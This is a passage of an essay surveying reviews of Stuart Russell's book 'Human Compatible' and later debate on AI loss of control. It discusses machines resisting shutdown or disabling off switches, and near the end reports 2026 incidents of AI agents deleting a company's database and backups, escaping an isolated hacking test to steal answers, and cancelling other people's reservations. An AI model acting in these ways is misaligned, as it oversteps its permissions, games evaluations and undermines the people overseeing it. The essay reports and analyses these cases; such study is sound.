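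Russell would deny that a machine needs purposes of its own to be dangerous. He writes that machines have none, so people have to supply them. In the King Midas problem, the machine causes a disaster by obeying a human purpose, and McConnachie's argument does not rule this out. Russell also doesn't want machines to acquire their own purposes. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that a safe machine would have no purpose except to realise human values, and no innate desire to protect itself.

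Russell also has a much broader notion of purpose than McConnachie. He describes the bacterium *E. coli*, which has no brain, as wanting glucose. In 2020 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the podcast *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that a continuum runs from thermostats to people and beyond. The objective and the surroundings mainly differ in how complicated they are. In his view, an agent has a purpose if it acts as if it were pursuing a goal. When a finger comes towards someone's eye, the eyelid closes without any calculation that a poke would hurt, but closing it is still rational.

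Russell supports this "as if" with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from rules that are hard to reject. One rule is that preferences must not be circular. Someone with circular preferences might pay a dollar to swap a plain pizza for a sausage one, another dollar to swap that for pineapple, and a third to swap the pineapple for plain, ending up with the same pizza and three dollars less. The theorem proves that anyone who obeys all the rules chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some way of putting values on the outcomes. None of the rules requires the chooser to feel anything. Russell told Carroll that real people and machines can only approximate this ideal, because finding the best action often takes far too much computation.

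McConnachie could answer that acting as if one had a purpose is what he means by mimicking one. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't make the machine any safer, just as a heat-seeking missile is no less dangerous to a pilot if it only mimics pursuit.

### What the code can and cannot show

Russell's main argument in the book is that if a program's code shows that it will destroy humanity, learning whether it is conscious would not change the prediction. He concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". Before the book, he had written that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*.

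The argument is sound for any program that exists, but it assumes that an unconscious program could be that competent. Russell's claim that no behaviour requires consciousness would justify this assumption, but in the same paragraph he says that nobody knows anything about consciousness. If that were literally true, he could not know that consciousness is unnecessary for writing a great novel or running a country. McConnachie was right that Russell passes over a real question.

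An appeal to consciousness rules out the danger, however, only if superintelligence requires consciousness and computers can never have it. If computers can become conscious, a conscious superintelligence with a bad goal would be as dangerous as any other.

*The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* comes closer to defending both claims. It lists the lack of consciousness first among the problems it says will keep computers from replicating the human mind, and compares the hope of doing so to an ape trying to reach the moon by climbing trees. But a machine could take control of people's future without replicating their minds. It would need to plan better than they do, and chess programs already do that on a small scale, though no one supposes they are conscious.

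Many philosophers define intelligence and consciousness as separate things. The Catholic magazine Commonweal quotes David Chalmers, who said in 2019 that intelligence is a matter of what systems can do and "what outputs they can produce given their inputs". *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* likewise holds that consciousness is not primarily about what a system does. Vinding's *Consciousness* quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which leaves open whether such a mind would have any experiences. Under these definitions, an unconscious superintelligence is not a contradiction in terms, but it may still be impossible to build.

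Progress since 2019 is better evidence for Russell. Air Mail's *The View from Here* (2026) says that people seem to have reached the point where they can't tell a machine from a human, which was Alan Turing's test for human-level intelligence. Yet *AI and Consciousness*, a book from the same year, opens by saying that experts do not know whether AI systems will soon be conscious. Engineers have therefore made machines far more capable without first solving the problem of consciousness, which McConnachie called the biggest. This doesn't prove that the machines lack consciousness.

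Consciousness would matter a great deal to a different question, how people ought to treat machines. *AI and Consciousness* treats it as possible that AI systems will be "capable of genuine feeling" within five to thirty years. Russell wants people to keep absolute power over their machines, including the power to switch them off. If the machines could suffer, that power would need a moral defence, and an argument about predicting a program's behaviour from its code would not provide one.

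### Living with an uncertain machine

Vernon, a psychotherapist and the author of *A Secret History of Christianity*, thinks the book's ideas will satisfy both general readers and specialists, and he has no complaint about its difficulty. He accepts that machines more intelligent than people should worry us even if they are unlikely to arrive this century. Russell's own guess is slightly earlier, at about eighty years. Vernon also anticipates the answer to McConnachie, writing that Russell's silence about consciousness "is no comfort" because machines don't need to be conscious to outsmart people.

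Vernon doubts Russell's remedy more than the danger. As he summarizes it, Russell wants people to program machines to benefit humans while making sure that "exactly what this entails remains unclear". Vernon presumes that this is technically possible but doubts that it is "humanly possible". He argues that such uncertainty is hard to live with and that the people with the resources to build AI probably have clear goals in life rather than open-ended ones.

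This partly misplaces the uncertainty. In Russell's design, the machine is uncertain about what people want and becomes less so as it watches them. An owner who knows exactly what he wants can still benefit from a machine that checks before it acts. Russell does say that people are uncertain about their own objectives, but his machines would not add to that uncertainty.

Vernon's remark about the builders is more telling because it concerns incentives, which a proof that the design is safe would not address. A company founder with one overriding ambition may not want a machine that keeps asking permission or gives weight to what everybody else wants. He could easily prefer one that takes his goal as final, as in the standard model. Russell's design could be correct and still be rejected because of the temperament of the people who pay for AI.

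### Forgetting what it means to be human

Vernon's "real fear" is that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human. He evidently considered this his main point, since he republished the review on his own website as *AI and forgetting being human*. He complains that the cognitive science behind AI tends to reduce intelligence to decision-making. In his view, it leaves out the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen, Freud and Bach, and the spiritual intelligence behind the visions of Hildegard and Dante. This sort of intelligence, he writes, "requires an awake consciousness".

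Consciousness matters to Vernon for a different reason than it does to McConnachie. Vernon doesn't doubt that an unconscious machine could outwit people, but he worries that people will come to value only what such a machine can do. That could happen with machines no cleverer than those of 2019, or with no machines at all, if enough people accepted that thinking is only choosing well. He would still have this worry if superintelligence were proved impossible or the problem of control were perfectly solved. A machine that served people flawlessly might even increase the danger by giving them more reason to depend on it.

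Vernon's fear resembles Russell's own warning about enfeeblement, and Sample's *Guardian* review has a similar ending. But enfeeblement is a loss of skill, and someone could keep every practical skill and still lose what Vernon has in mind.

"Blind" is somewhat unfair to Russell, who lists wisdom, wit, imagination and creativity among the characteristics that "may be essential for making an agent intelligent, or they may not". He hopes AI research will help explain what they contribute. But he asks only whether they help an agent act successfully, while Vernon thinks Dante's visions are worth having even if they help nobody do anything. Russell could accept Vernon's point without changing his argument about control, because a machine that cannot appreciate Dante could still resist being switched off.

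Vernon gives no evidence that dependence on machines has this effect, and it would be hard to measure. Russell does describe an animal, the pygmy three-toed sloth, that may be dying out from an apparent addiction to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats on a small island off Panama. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that a species can be harmed by its own comforts without any intelligent opponent.

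Vernon also quotes Russell's prediction that "we will need to become good at being human", and objects that Russell explains little of what this would involve. Russell's idea of an economy in which people coach, teach and console one another is a partial answer, but it is more about how people would earn a living than about what would give their lives purpose. Vernon doesn't mention Russell's gorilla or King Midas comparisons, or discuss any particular AI product or misuse.

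### Midas and the forbidden fruit

The AI and Faith reviewer, who writes from a Christian standpoint, accepts Russell's argument almost entirely. The reviewer finds his criticism of conventional AI "especially powerful" because he is, in the reviewer's view, one of the world's foremost AI experts. The reviewer retells the story of King Midas and uses HAL to show how hard it may be to keep power over machines, but leaves out the gorilla problem and the chapter on misuse. The reviewer also notes in passing, without objection, that superintelligence does not require consciousness.

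Under the heading "Machine Superintelligence is (Sort of) Here", the reviewer writes that machines already surpass people in many narrow areas, and that these partly superintelligent systems will begin to pose many of the same problems as a general superintelligence. The review says little else about present-day AI. The heading uses "superintelligence" too loosely, because a machine that is unbeatable at one task may have no information about off switches or the people who use them. The reviewer also likens Russell's three principles to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, although Russell's are meant to guide the designers of robots, not to be rules that robots obey.

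AI and Faith's review of *Human Compatible* focuses on human pride. It traces the standard model to a belief that people are "sufficiently god-like" to specify exactly what a superintelligent machine should pursue. The reviewer compares this to the wish to be like God, about which Adam and Eve "might offer a cautionary rebuke". Vernon instead defends the uniqueness of human beings, a subject AI and Faith took up in a separate article about *2084*, a book on AI by the mathematician and Christian apologist John Lennox. For that article's writer, the key issue in the book was whether one can argue for human distinctiveness and dignity.

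The comparison suits Russell's argument better than it may seem. In Genesis, the serpent promises Eve that she and Adam will be like God, knowing good and evil, and a designer would need something close to that knowledge to write down a complete objective for a machine. Russell proposes that we admit nobody has this knowledge and build machines that don't treat their objectives as complete.

But the reviewer also takes from Midas the broader lesson that humans are not wise enough to wield superpowers safely. If so, specifying goals better will not be enough, because a machine that faithfully served human preferences would still give unwise people enormous power. Russell wants to build such machines and expects a golden age if all goes well. The reviewer praises his proposal as radical without asking whether keeping absolute power over a superintelligent machine is itself an attempt to be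 like God.

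## The Wall Street Journal and the American review press

Matthew Hutson reviewed *Human Compatible* in *The Wall Street Journal* on 19 November 2019, together with computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's more sceptical book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Hutson is a freelance science writer in New York who covers psychology and AI, according to his proto.life biography. The news site WhoWhatWhy, which interviewed him for a podcast, reports that he has a background in cognitive neuroscience and later wrote "Can We Stop Runaway AI" for *The New Yorker*.

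### Whose preferences

In the passage Book Marks reprints, Hutson discusses Russell's remedy rather than the danger. He enjoys the book's "delicious excursion" into utilitarianism and the psychology of preferences. He asks how to balance the wants of different people, or of one person at different times, and whether there is "even a singular self with coherent desires".

Russell needs answers because he wants machines to satisfy human preferences and to learn them from behaviour. Utilitarians balance people's wants by adding them up:

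W = Σ *U*ᵢ

Here *U*ᵢ is the value that person *i* places on an outcome, and the machine picks the outcome with the highest total, W. Suppose it has two options that affect Ann and Ben:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total | Total if Ben's numbers are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The machine chooses A with the original numbers and B with the doubled ones. Doubling every value leaves Ben's ranking of outcomes and gambles unchanged, so both sets of numbers predict the same choices by him. The machine cannot learn which scale to use by watching what he chooses, so somebody has to supply a rule for comparing his satisfaction with Ann's.

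Thornhill had already used his example of a Midas who changes his mind to raise the problem that one person may want different things at different times. Hutson's doubt that people have a coherent self is more fundamental. If someone's preferences are circular, like those of the pizza buyer who keeps paying to swap, no single set of values explains their choices, and the machine has nothing definite to learn.

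Russell devotes a 35-page chapter, "Complications: Us", to such difficulties. It is nearly three times as long as the chapter that discusses gorillas and King Midas, neither of which appears in the reprinted passage. Hutson's questions don't show whether he expected superintelligence, because they would also arise for a household assistant with two owners.

### Mitchell's book beside Russell's

The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, an October 2019 review of Mitchell's book, retells one of her examples. Researchers trained a neural network on nature photographs, which usually showed animals in focus against blurred backgrounds, and it learned to associate animals with blurry backgrounds. Mitchell explains that a machine will learn any statistical pattern in its data, even an irrelevant one, "instead of what you wanted it to learn".

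Russell and Mitchell largely agreed about the machines of 2019. Russell wrote that faster hardware would not be enough, because "we don't yet know how to make a machine really intelligent". A joint review of their books can still easily look like a debate about whether machines will ever be intelligent, with Russell saying they will and Mitchell disagreeing.

The blurred photographs also support both Mitchell and Russell. They show how little the network understood about animals, which was Mitchell's point. They also show a machine scoring well on what its designers measured without doing what they wanted, which is close to Russell's King Midas problem. But a blurred photograph with no animal in it will fool this network, and its designers can then correct it, whereas Russell worries about a machine competent enough to succeed at the wrong thing.

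Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts Russell among the optimists. She lists his remark about superintelligence arriving in his children's lifetime alongside predictions by enthusiasts such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, to illustrate the overconfidence that has repeatedly ended in an "AI winter", when interest and funding collapse. Russell's forecast does assume that AI researchers will succeed, though he hedged it. Mitchell's own scepticism has held up poorly in at least one respect, since the conversational companions she listed among unexpectedly difficult technologies are now ordinary consumer products.

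Many readers encountered this disagreement on the opinion pages of *The New York Times*. In an article on 8 October 2019, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell replied on 31 October that people shouldn't be scared of such machines, arguing, as Leslie had in *Nature*, that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense.

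### Notices for booksellers and librarians

*Kirkus Reviews* and *Library Journal* publish short notices that help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Their notices of *Human Compatible* would give a buyer quite different ideas of the book.

The anonymous Kirkus reviewer concentrates on control and calls the book "a strong case for planning for the day when machines can outsmart us". The review omits Russell's gorilla comparison but keeps its gist by quoting his remark that "making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea" and the phrase about a second intelligent species. Without the comparison itself, readers of the review have to take the warning on trust. The reviewer also leaves out King Midas, but explains that Russell wants to replace machines that have fixed objectives with ones that ask permission, try things out on a small scale and accept correction. The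 reviewer briefly mentions misuse, giving automated blackmail and autonomous weapons as examples.

The reviewer also finds reassurance in Russell's judgment that a team of leading experts with unlimited resources would fail if asked to build a human-level system at once, and concludes that there is still time to change course. That was reasonable in 2019, but it doesn't show how much time there was. Russell thought the most important missing step was a way for machines to discover useful abstract actions for themselves. A robot, for instance, would have to work out that standing up is useful because it makes walking and shaking hands possible. He wrote that this advance "could occur any moment", perhaps by combining existing ideas.

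Jim Hahn's review in Library Journal opens with the "alarming proposition" that out-of-control AI may lead to conflict between people and machines. But he treats the misuse of AI as the book's "keystone", though it takes up one chapter of ten and about 11 per cent of the main text. He describes autonomous weapons, digital surveillance and the automation of work as "harbingers" of a possible conflict between superintelligence and humanity.

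The word "harbingers" conflates two dangers, since a weapon that obeys its owner is a poor early sign of machines that escape control. Hahn no longer mentions superintelligence in his verdict, where he recommends the book to "technology enthusiasts" who want to know what makes AI valuable and what is disconcerting about its misuse. A librarian who read only the verdict would not learn that most of the second half of the book is about keeping control of superintelligent machines.

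A better example of a harbinger appears in *Human Compatible: A timely warning on the future of AI*, a March 2020 review on the technology news site The Next Web. The reviewer observes that recommendation systems pursue clicks and screen time regardless of the harm to users, and warns that a superintelligent machine fixed on a single goal would eventually sacrifice humanity to it. Both cases involve a badly chosen objective, so the harm from recommendation systems is evidence about the danger from superintelligent machines. Like the Kirkus reviewer, this one omits the gorilla comparison but still asks whether people can maintain their supremacy among more intelligent machines, and answers "probably not" unless the problem gets more attention.

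The same reviewer reports that nearly all leading researchers thought human-level AI was at least half a century away. But in surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, which Mitchell cites, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060, twenty to forty years after the review.

### Hemphill on regulation

The Cato Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, published Thomas Hemphill's review in its *Cato Journal* in 2020. Hemphill quotes the gorilla problem but not the King Midas problem, and he thinks that ignoring a possible catastrophe from superintelligence "would be highly risky". He slightly misstates the off-switch problem, writing that people will find it impossible to disable the switch, whereas Russell fears that the machine will disable it.

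Much of the review concerns who will govern AI. Hemphill notes that rules on privacy, data exchange and racial bias were emerging in 2019, but that Russell had no recommendations on control that a government could implement. He had none because "safe and controllable" had no precise definition, so an inspector could not have checked whether a system complied. Russell thought that once researchers had a definition, regulators might require software to follow approved design templates. He also wanted channels for reporting problems, professional codes of conduct, and university courses that teach the relevant theorems.

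Hemphill takes care to separate Russell from the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should hold back a potentially harmful technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He thinks people have used that principle for political reasons to block innovations that would have done more good than harm. He credits Russell instead with "responsible innovation", in which everyone involved accepts individual and collective responsibility for the results.

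He is right about research, which Russell doesn't want to ban, but the distinction is less clear for finished products. A rule that companies may sell only systems built to an approved safe template would put the burden of proof on the maker, much as the precautionary principle does. Free-market readers who support Russell's three principles might be less willing to support the law needed to enforce them.

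Hemphill also gives good reasons to doubt that a sense of responsibility will be enough. He reports that competition to release the first fully autonomous car encourages companies to cut corners on safety, and that a country with advanced AI could outcompete any rival it did not share the technology with. Under such pressure, a careful company may lose to a careless one. He says technology companies must consider all the consequences of their designs, but he names no penalty for those that don't.

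Hemphill supports this view by citing Melvin Kranzberg, a historian of technology, who held that technology is "a very human activity". He adds a remark by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that technology "doesn't want anything", so people must decide how to use it. Cook's remark applies better to the misuse of AI than to the loss of control over it. A machine built on the standard model does have an objective, and it may keep pursuing that objective after its users have changed their minds. Kranzberg's warning about the unforeseen effects of using "apparently benign technologies" on a massive scale is much closer to Russell's argument.

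### Ratings and quotations

Book Marks summarizes a book's reception, but its ratings are a poor measure of whether reviewers believed the argument. According to Book Marks, its staff rate each review as Rave, Positive, Mixed or Pan, and average the ratings once at least three outlets have reviewed a book. The ratings reflect how much a critic admired the book's content and form, so a review could be rated a Rave for praising Russell's prose even if the critic doubted that superintelligence will ever exist.

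In *Book Marks Gets a Makeover*, Hunter explains why the site he co-created dropped its letter grades. A book with a dozen middling reviews could get the same grade as one with ten raves and two pans. The newer system shows how many reviews fall into each category, which is more informative for a book like *Human Compatible*, which the *Guardian* critic loved but the *Nature* critic did not.

Every review counts equally, so a short trade notice has as much weight as a long essay. When there are few reviews, the average also depends heavily on which ones the staff include. Suppose, for illustration, that a Rave is worth 4 points, a Positive 3, a Mixed 2 and a Pan 1. Four Positives and a Pan would average 2.6, and adding two Raves would raise the average to 3.

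The page for *Human Compatible* has only five reviews, from *The Wall Street Journal*, *Library Journal*, *The Times*, *Nature* and Kirkus. The site accepts reviews for three months after publication, which excludes Dihal's and Hemphill's. But the page also omits Sample's review in *The Guardian* and Waters's in the *Financial Times*, although both appeared within that period and both papers are on the site's list of sources. *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The New Yorker* are also on the list, so their absence from the page is poor evidence that they didn't review the book. *Science* is not on the list.

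The excerpts are also selective. Book Marks staff choose passages that represent a critic's overall stance, and these may not include the critic's view on extinction. Among the trade notices, the Kirkus excerpt leaves out the second intelligent species, and the *Library Journal* excerpt gives only the verdict, without the conflict between people and machines. Someone who read only Hahn's excerpt would wrongly conclude that he had ignored superintelligence. Hutson and McConnachie may likewise have written about gorillas, Midas or the likelihood of disaster in passages that the site did not reprint.

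Publishers have a stronger reason to be selective, since they print quotations to sell the book. The opening pages of the Penguin paperback contain praise from five press reviews and nine individuals, but nothing from Leslie's review. They quote Hutson as "A delicious excursion . . . Russell's exciting book goes deep". The quotation omits his words about utilitarianism and preferences, so his comment on one part of the book seems to describe all of it. Of the five press quotations, only Sample's mentions disaster. The others praise the writing, the reasoning or the scholarship, and the warnings about AI come mostly from scientists and other authors.

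Russell's Berkeley centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, edited the Kirkus notice in a similar way. Its *Human Compatible Out In Stores* has the phrase "Authoritative (and) accessible", which joins a description of the book to one of its author. The centre also cut the reviewer's comment, kept by Book Marks, that some readers would find Russell's detailed explanations challenging.

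## Readers outside the press, and how the book has been read since 2023

The two best-known bloggers who reviewed *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson, had both been arguing about superintelligence for years. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex, and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, writes Overcoming Bias. Their readers knew the subject, so the two reviewers could spend less time introducing it than newspaper critics did.

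### A book as proof

Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, valued it partly because it existed. He called it "a crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose since 2014, but Bostrom is a philosopher, while Russell wrote the leading textbook on AI. But the book shows only that one eminent researcher was worried, and the chapter Alexander liked best consists largely of Russell's replies to others who were not.

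Alexander also admired how normal Russell made the danger sound, and could imagine his mother reading the book and nodding along. Bostrom had explored outrageous possibilities, such as a machine that freezes everyone so that it doesn't count as having destroyed them. Russell starts with Facebook and self-driving cars, explains that such systems do what people tell them instead of what people want, and argues that future machines will have the same fault. Alexander quotes Russell's remark that chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it, and he retells the paperclip story, but he mentions neither gorillas nor King Midas.

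He found Russell's remedy encouraging, but he explains a technical difficulty with it. A machine of Russell's design starts with a probability for each thing a person might want, and revises it by Bayes' rule as it watches what the person does:

P(*preference* | *behaviour*) ∝ P(*behaviour* | *preference*) × P(*preference*)

The last term is the probability the machine assigned to that preference beforehand. If it is zero, the result is zero whatever the person does. In an example from the book, a robot gathers excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. The robot cannot discover this pattern if it assigned it zero probability, but a robot that allows for every possible pattern will learn only what she wanted at one minute of one day, in one room. Russell admits that there is "no working example"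 of a machine that solves this problem.

### Crying wolf

Alexander's main complaint was about the chapter on misuse, which Leslie had praised in *Nature*. He thought there was only weak evidence that deepfakes, biased algorithms, automation and social media were doing as much harm as the press claimed. He wrote that careful readers would notice that Russell knew this, but less careful readers would miss it. He feared that in 2040 people might ask why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had once panicked about deepfakes.

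He was too quick to dismiss some of these harms. He wrote that deepfakes had led to nothing worse than teenagers making pornography, but that is a serious harm to the people shown in it. He did see a real weakness in Russell's method of arguing from present-day harms. If social media algorithms turned out never to have made anyone more extreme, the King Midas problem would lose its most familiar example, although the reasoning about fixed goals would be unaffected. Deepfakes don't bear on that reasoning, because people make them on purpose.

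### How much Russell asks for

Hanson reviewed the book on Overcoming Bias later in 2020, in *Russell's Human Compatible*. He concentrated on what Russell wants researchers to do and said almost nothing about gorillas, Midas or existing AI. Russell had approvingly quoted Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start work. Hanson replied that Russell was really asking for a huge and expensive change. Most software pursues a simple fixed objective, and Russell wants engineers to build machines that infer everything people care about from everything they do. Hanson thought Russell had not made "a remotely sufficient case" for this.

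Hanson was right that Russell is asking for a large change, since Russell writes of steering AI "in a radically new direction". But Hanson exaggerated how much existing software would have to change. For instance, the off-switch problem is no reason to rebuild a route planner.

Hanson also thought it was too early to act. He argued that engineers have nearly always waited until they knew roughly how a system would work before trying to prevent its particular failures. Future AI might consist of many small services, none acting on a global scale, as the engineer Eric Drexler has suggested. Russell's asteroid has a known path and date, but Hanson thought the warning about AI was more like a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best response would have been to save resources and wait to learn more.

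Wealthy companies were trying to build more capable AI in 2020, whereas nobody was trying to build a nuclear weapon in 1500. Hanson's general point is still good, because researchers who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. But waiting works only if enough time remains once the design is known. A commenter on Alexander's review illustrated this with a story set in 2320, in which engineers have finished a superintelligent computer without any thought for safety and another team arrives just in time with a bolt-on box that makes it safe. The commenter expected nobody to find this plausible, even with three hundred years to prepare.

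Russell has since described the same problem in terms of time. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that a transition comes before any loss of control, when the time left before machines reach that level becomes shorter than the time people need to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think "we have already passed that point".

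Two of Hanson's other objections concern machines that Russell rules out. Russell dismisses electronic copies of human brains as obviously a bad idea, because nobody would understand how they worked. Hanson, who had written a book about such copies, answered that human aims are just as opaque, so by the same argument, people should not have children. The comparison leaves out that a computer could run a million copies of one brain, which makes a single bad one much more dangerous. Russell also fears that a robot loyal only to its owner would secretly steal for her. Hanson replied that if nearly everyone had such a robot, the other robots would catch the thief. That is plausible as long as no robot is far more capable than the rest.

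### Thirty readers on Goodreads

Ordinary readers liked the book. On 10 July 2026, Goodreads showed 5,121 ratings:

- five stars: 1,628
- four stars: 2,285
- three stars: 1,011
- two stars: 160
- one star: 37

The ratings average 4.04 stars. The site also had 605 written reviews, and the book's page displayed thirty of them, dated from September 2019 to January 2025. The table shows how many of those thirty mention each subject.

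| Subject | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Russell's three principles, all listed | 7 |
| Loss of jobs | 5 |
| Misuse of AI, at length | 3 |
| Gorilla problem, by name | 2 |
| King Midas problem, by name | 1 |

Alex Railean, the only reader who named both images, disagreed with the gorilla comparison because gorillas did not produce humans, but thought Russell's point was clear. Another reader compared giving goals to AI with asking djinns for wishes, which illustrates the same problem as Russell's King Midas example. A third quoted a joke from Russell's first chapter, in which aliens e-mail humanity that they will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and get an out-of-office reply. A profile of Russell in TIME opens with the same joke.

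Readers were more likely to list the three principles than to mention either image. At least eight of the thirty treated loss of control as a real danger, and none dismissed it outright. Several doubted Russell's remedy. Max thought it naive to expect every developer to adopt his safeguards, when a single rogue system could "wreak havoc". Manny, who wrote one of the longest reviews, shared Russell's worry that a machine might satisfy people by changing what they want.

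The book's examples of present-day AI also put off at least one reader, Cav, who gave up about halfway through and said the last straw was a passage on correcting algorithms for bias. Alexander had thought that such examples made the book more persuasive because the press had already taught people to worry about them, but that depends on whether readers trust the newspapers that raised those worries.

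Two NetGalley reviewers praised the book as an introduction to AI and its ethics, and neither mentioned gorillas or Midas. One did not know whether engineers could use Russell's ideas, but thought this wasn't necessarily the point. Readers can admire the book in this way without forming any opinion about the risk.

The data scientist Robin Lovelace gave the book five out of five in February 2021. He develops software for planning cycle networks, which he considers about as harmless as technology can be, but the book left him open to the idea that his own work might have unintended consequences. He repeated Russell's asteroid argument but used neither of the two main images. He also warned that even if researchers followed Russell's principles exactly, a rogue researcher might ignore them or a superintelligent machine might talk people into releasing it. Lovelace took the book's 169 reviews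 on Amazon's British site and 164 on its American one as a sign that people were taking notice.

All these readers chose to read a book about the dangers of AI, and most of them finished it, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the public thinks. People who write reviews also tend to have stronger feelings than people who don't. Goodreads decides which of the 605 reviews to display first, so the thirty are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, two mentions of gorillas in thirty reviews would be consistent with a true share of about 1 to 22 per cent. A reader may also remember the gorillas without writing about them.

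### The 2023 reissue

Penguin reissued the book in Britain on 28 September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Penguin promised in its description that the book would explain "a future that is coming sooner than we think". That is hard to reconcile with Russell's guess of eighty years in the main text. Russell added a 26-page afterword on developments since 2019, twice as long as the chapter on gorillas and King Midas.

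Laurence, a Goodreads reader who reviewed the reissue in Dutch in May 2024, found the afterword particularly instructive because the AI models that had become famous were not the kind Russell had in mind in 2019. In Laurence's summary, systems like ChatGPT are even more of an unpredictable black box, but they are not superintelligent because their makers train them for a single function. Russell had made a similar point about black boxes to the US Senate in July 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces his statement that the internal principles of large language models are unknown, which causes "severe problems for safety and regulation".

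This makes the King Midas problem harder. Midas knew what he had wished for. The makers of a language model choose what to reward during training, but they cannot tell by inspecting the finished model what goal it is pursuing, if any. People might therefore have to deal with goals that nobody gave the machine, as well as goals that somebody stated badly.

### Gorillas without Midas

The economist Edoardo Campanella opened his February 2024 Project Syndicate essay, *Which AI Risks Matter?*, by writing that the "so-called gorilla problem haunts the field" of AI. The Taipei Times (2024) reprinted it in March. Most reviewers in 2019 had left out the gorillas, but Campanella begins and ends with them. He argues that humans, unlike the gorillas' ancestors, risk creating their successors by design, and that humans, unlike gorillas, would be able to regret it.

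Campanella discusses Russell's book alongside two other books. He takes from Russell the asteroid analogy, the three principles and the fear that humans will lose their "supremacy and autonomy". In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson argues that machines will never achieve true intelligence because nobody can write common sense down as rules. Campanella illustrates this with a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT for a secret number to guess, and it replies that the number is seven and invites the user to guess it. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman says it is too early to worry about superintelligence and proposes a practical test of whether an AI given $100,000 can build a business that makes a million.

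Campanella doesn't mention King Midas, which weakens his account of the off switch. He writes that a superintelligent machine would resist being turned off because self-preservation had become one of its core goals, but Russell's point is that it needs no such goal. Campanella then cites LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told an engineer it was deeply afraid of being turned off, though he concedes that it was probably echoing stories about machines that come to life. He would not have needed the example of a frightened machine if he had included Midas. Readers learn from the gorilla problem that they could lose control, and without another explanation they tend to assume that the machine wants to live.

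Russell went on using the gorilla comparison. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) lists the gorilla problem among the main topics of a two-hour interview with him in December 2025. But he did not invent it. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, credits it to the preface of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, cites a 2015 radio interview with Bostrom. A journalist's mention of gorillas is therefore weak evidence that anyone has been reading Russell.

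Brock was tired of political podcast guests comparing people with animals before anyone had said what intelligence meant. He wanted hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest was attributing to the software. He thought the gorilla comparison gave listeners "a picture of helplessness" but did not identify what a machine could do or how its abilities would become power over people who opposed it. The criticism is fair if the comparison is taken on its own. Russell answers it with the King Midas and off-switch problems, but listeners won't hear that answer from a guest who stops at the gorilla comparison.

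### Midas and the AI agents of 2026

By 2026 writers could illustrate the King Midas problem with real events. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) introduces the king's story with three incidents. In April an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, hit a problem during routine work at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, and the model broke out onto the internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. In a case reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

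All three agents completed their tasks in ways that the people in charge did not want. Schneier and Raghavan argue that Midas's mistake was about language as much as greed, since he could not list in advance every restriction on his wish. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Benchmarks that score only whether an agent finished the task would not measure this drift.

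The incidents are better evidence for Russell than the household robot that cooks the cat, because they happened. They also weaken Leslie's objection that nothing intelligent would behave like the machines in Russell's stories. A model that can break into a company's computers is intelligent in the sense that matters for safety, even if its method was absurd. But deleting a database falls far short of disabling an off switch to protect a goal, and none of the three incidents threatened humanity.

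On 5 December 2026, Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from the AI researcher Toby Walsh's new book, *God AI*. The extract uses the same Midas image as Russell, but its introduction describes the danger more narrowly, as a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. A better prompt can correct a bad one, but it does not help if the system learned to pursue the wrong thing during training.

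*Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports an interview in which Russell was still telling the Midas story and connecting it with the standard model, much as he had in the book. He said a fixed goal had been safe enough for a robot that could only move around a laboratory, because people could foresee most of what it might do. He also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because it had led people to think machines must know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

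Russell's design never required perfect alignment, since it relies on a machine that is unsure what people want. The Information nevertheless titled its interview with him *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which makes him sound as if he had given up.

### The Guardian in 2019 and 2025

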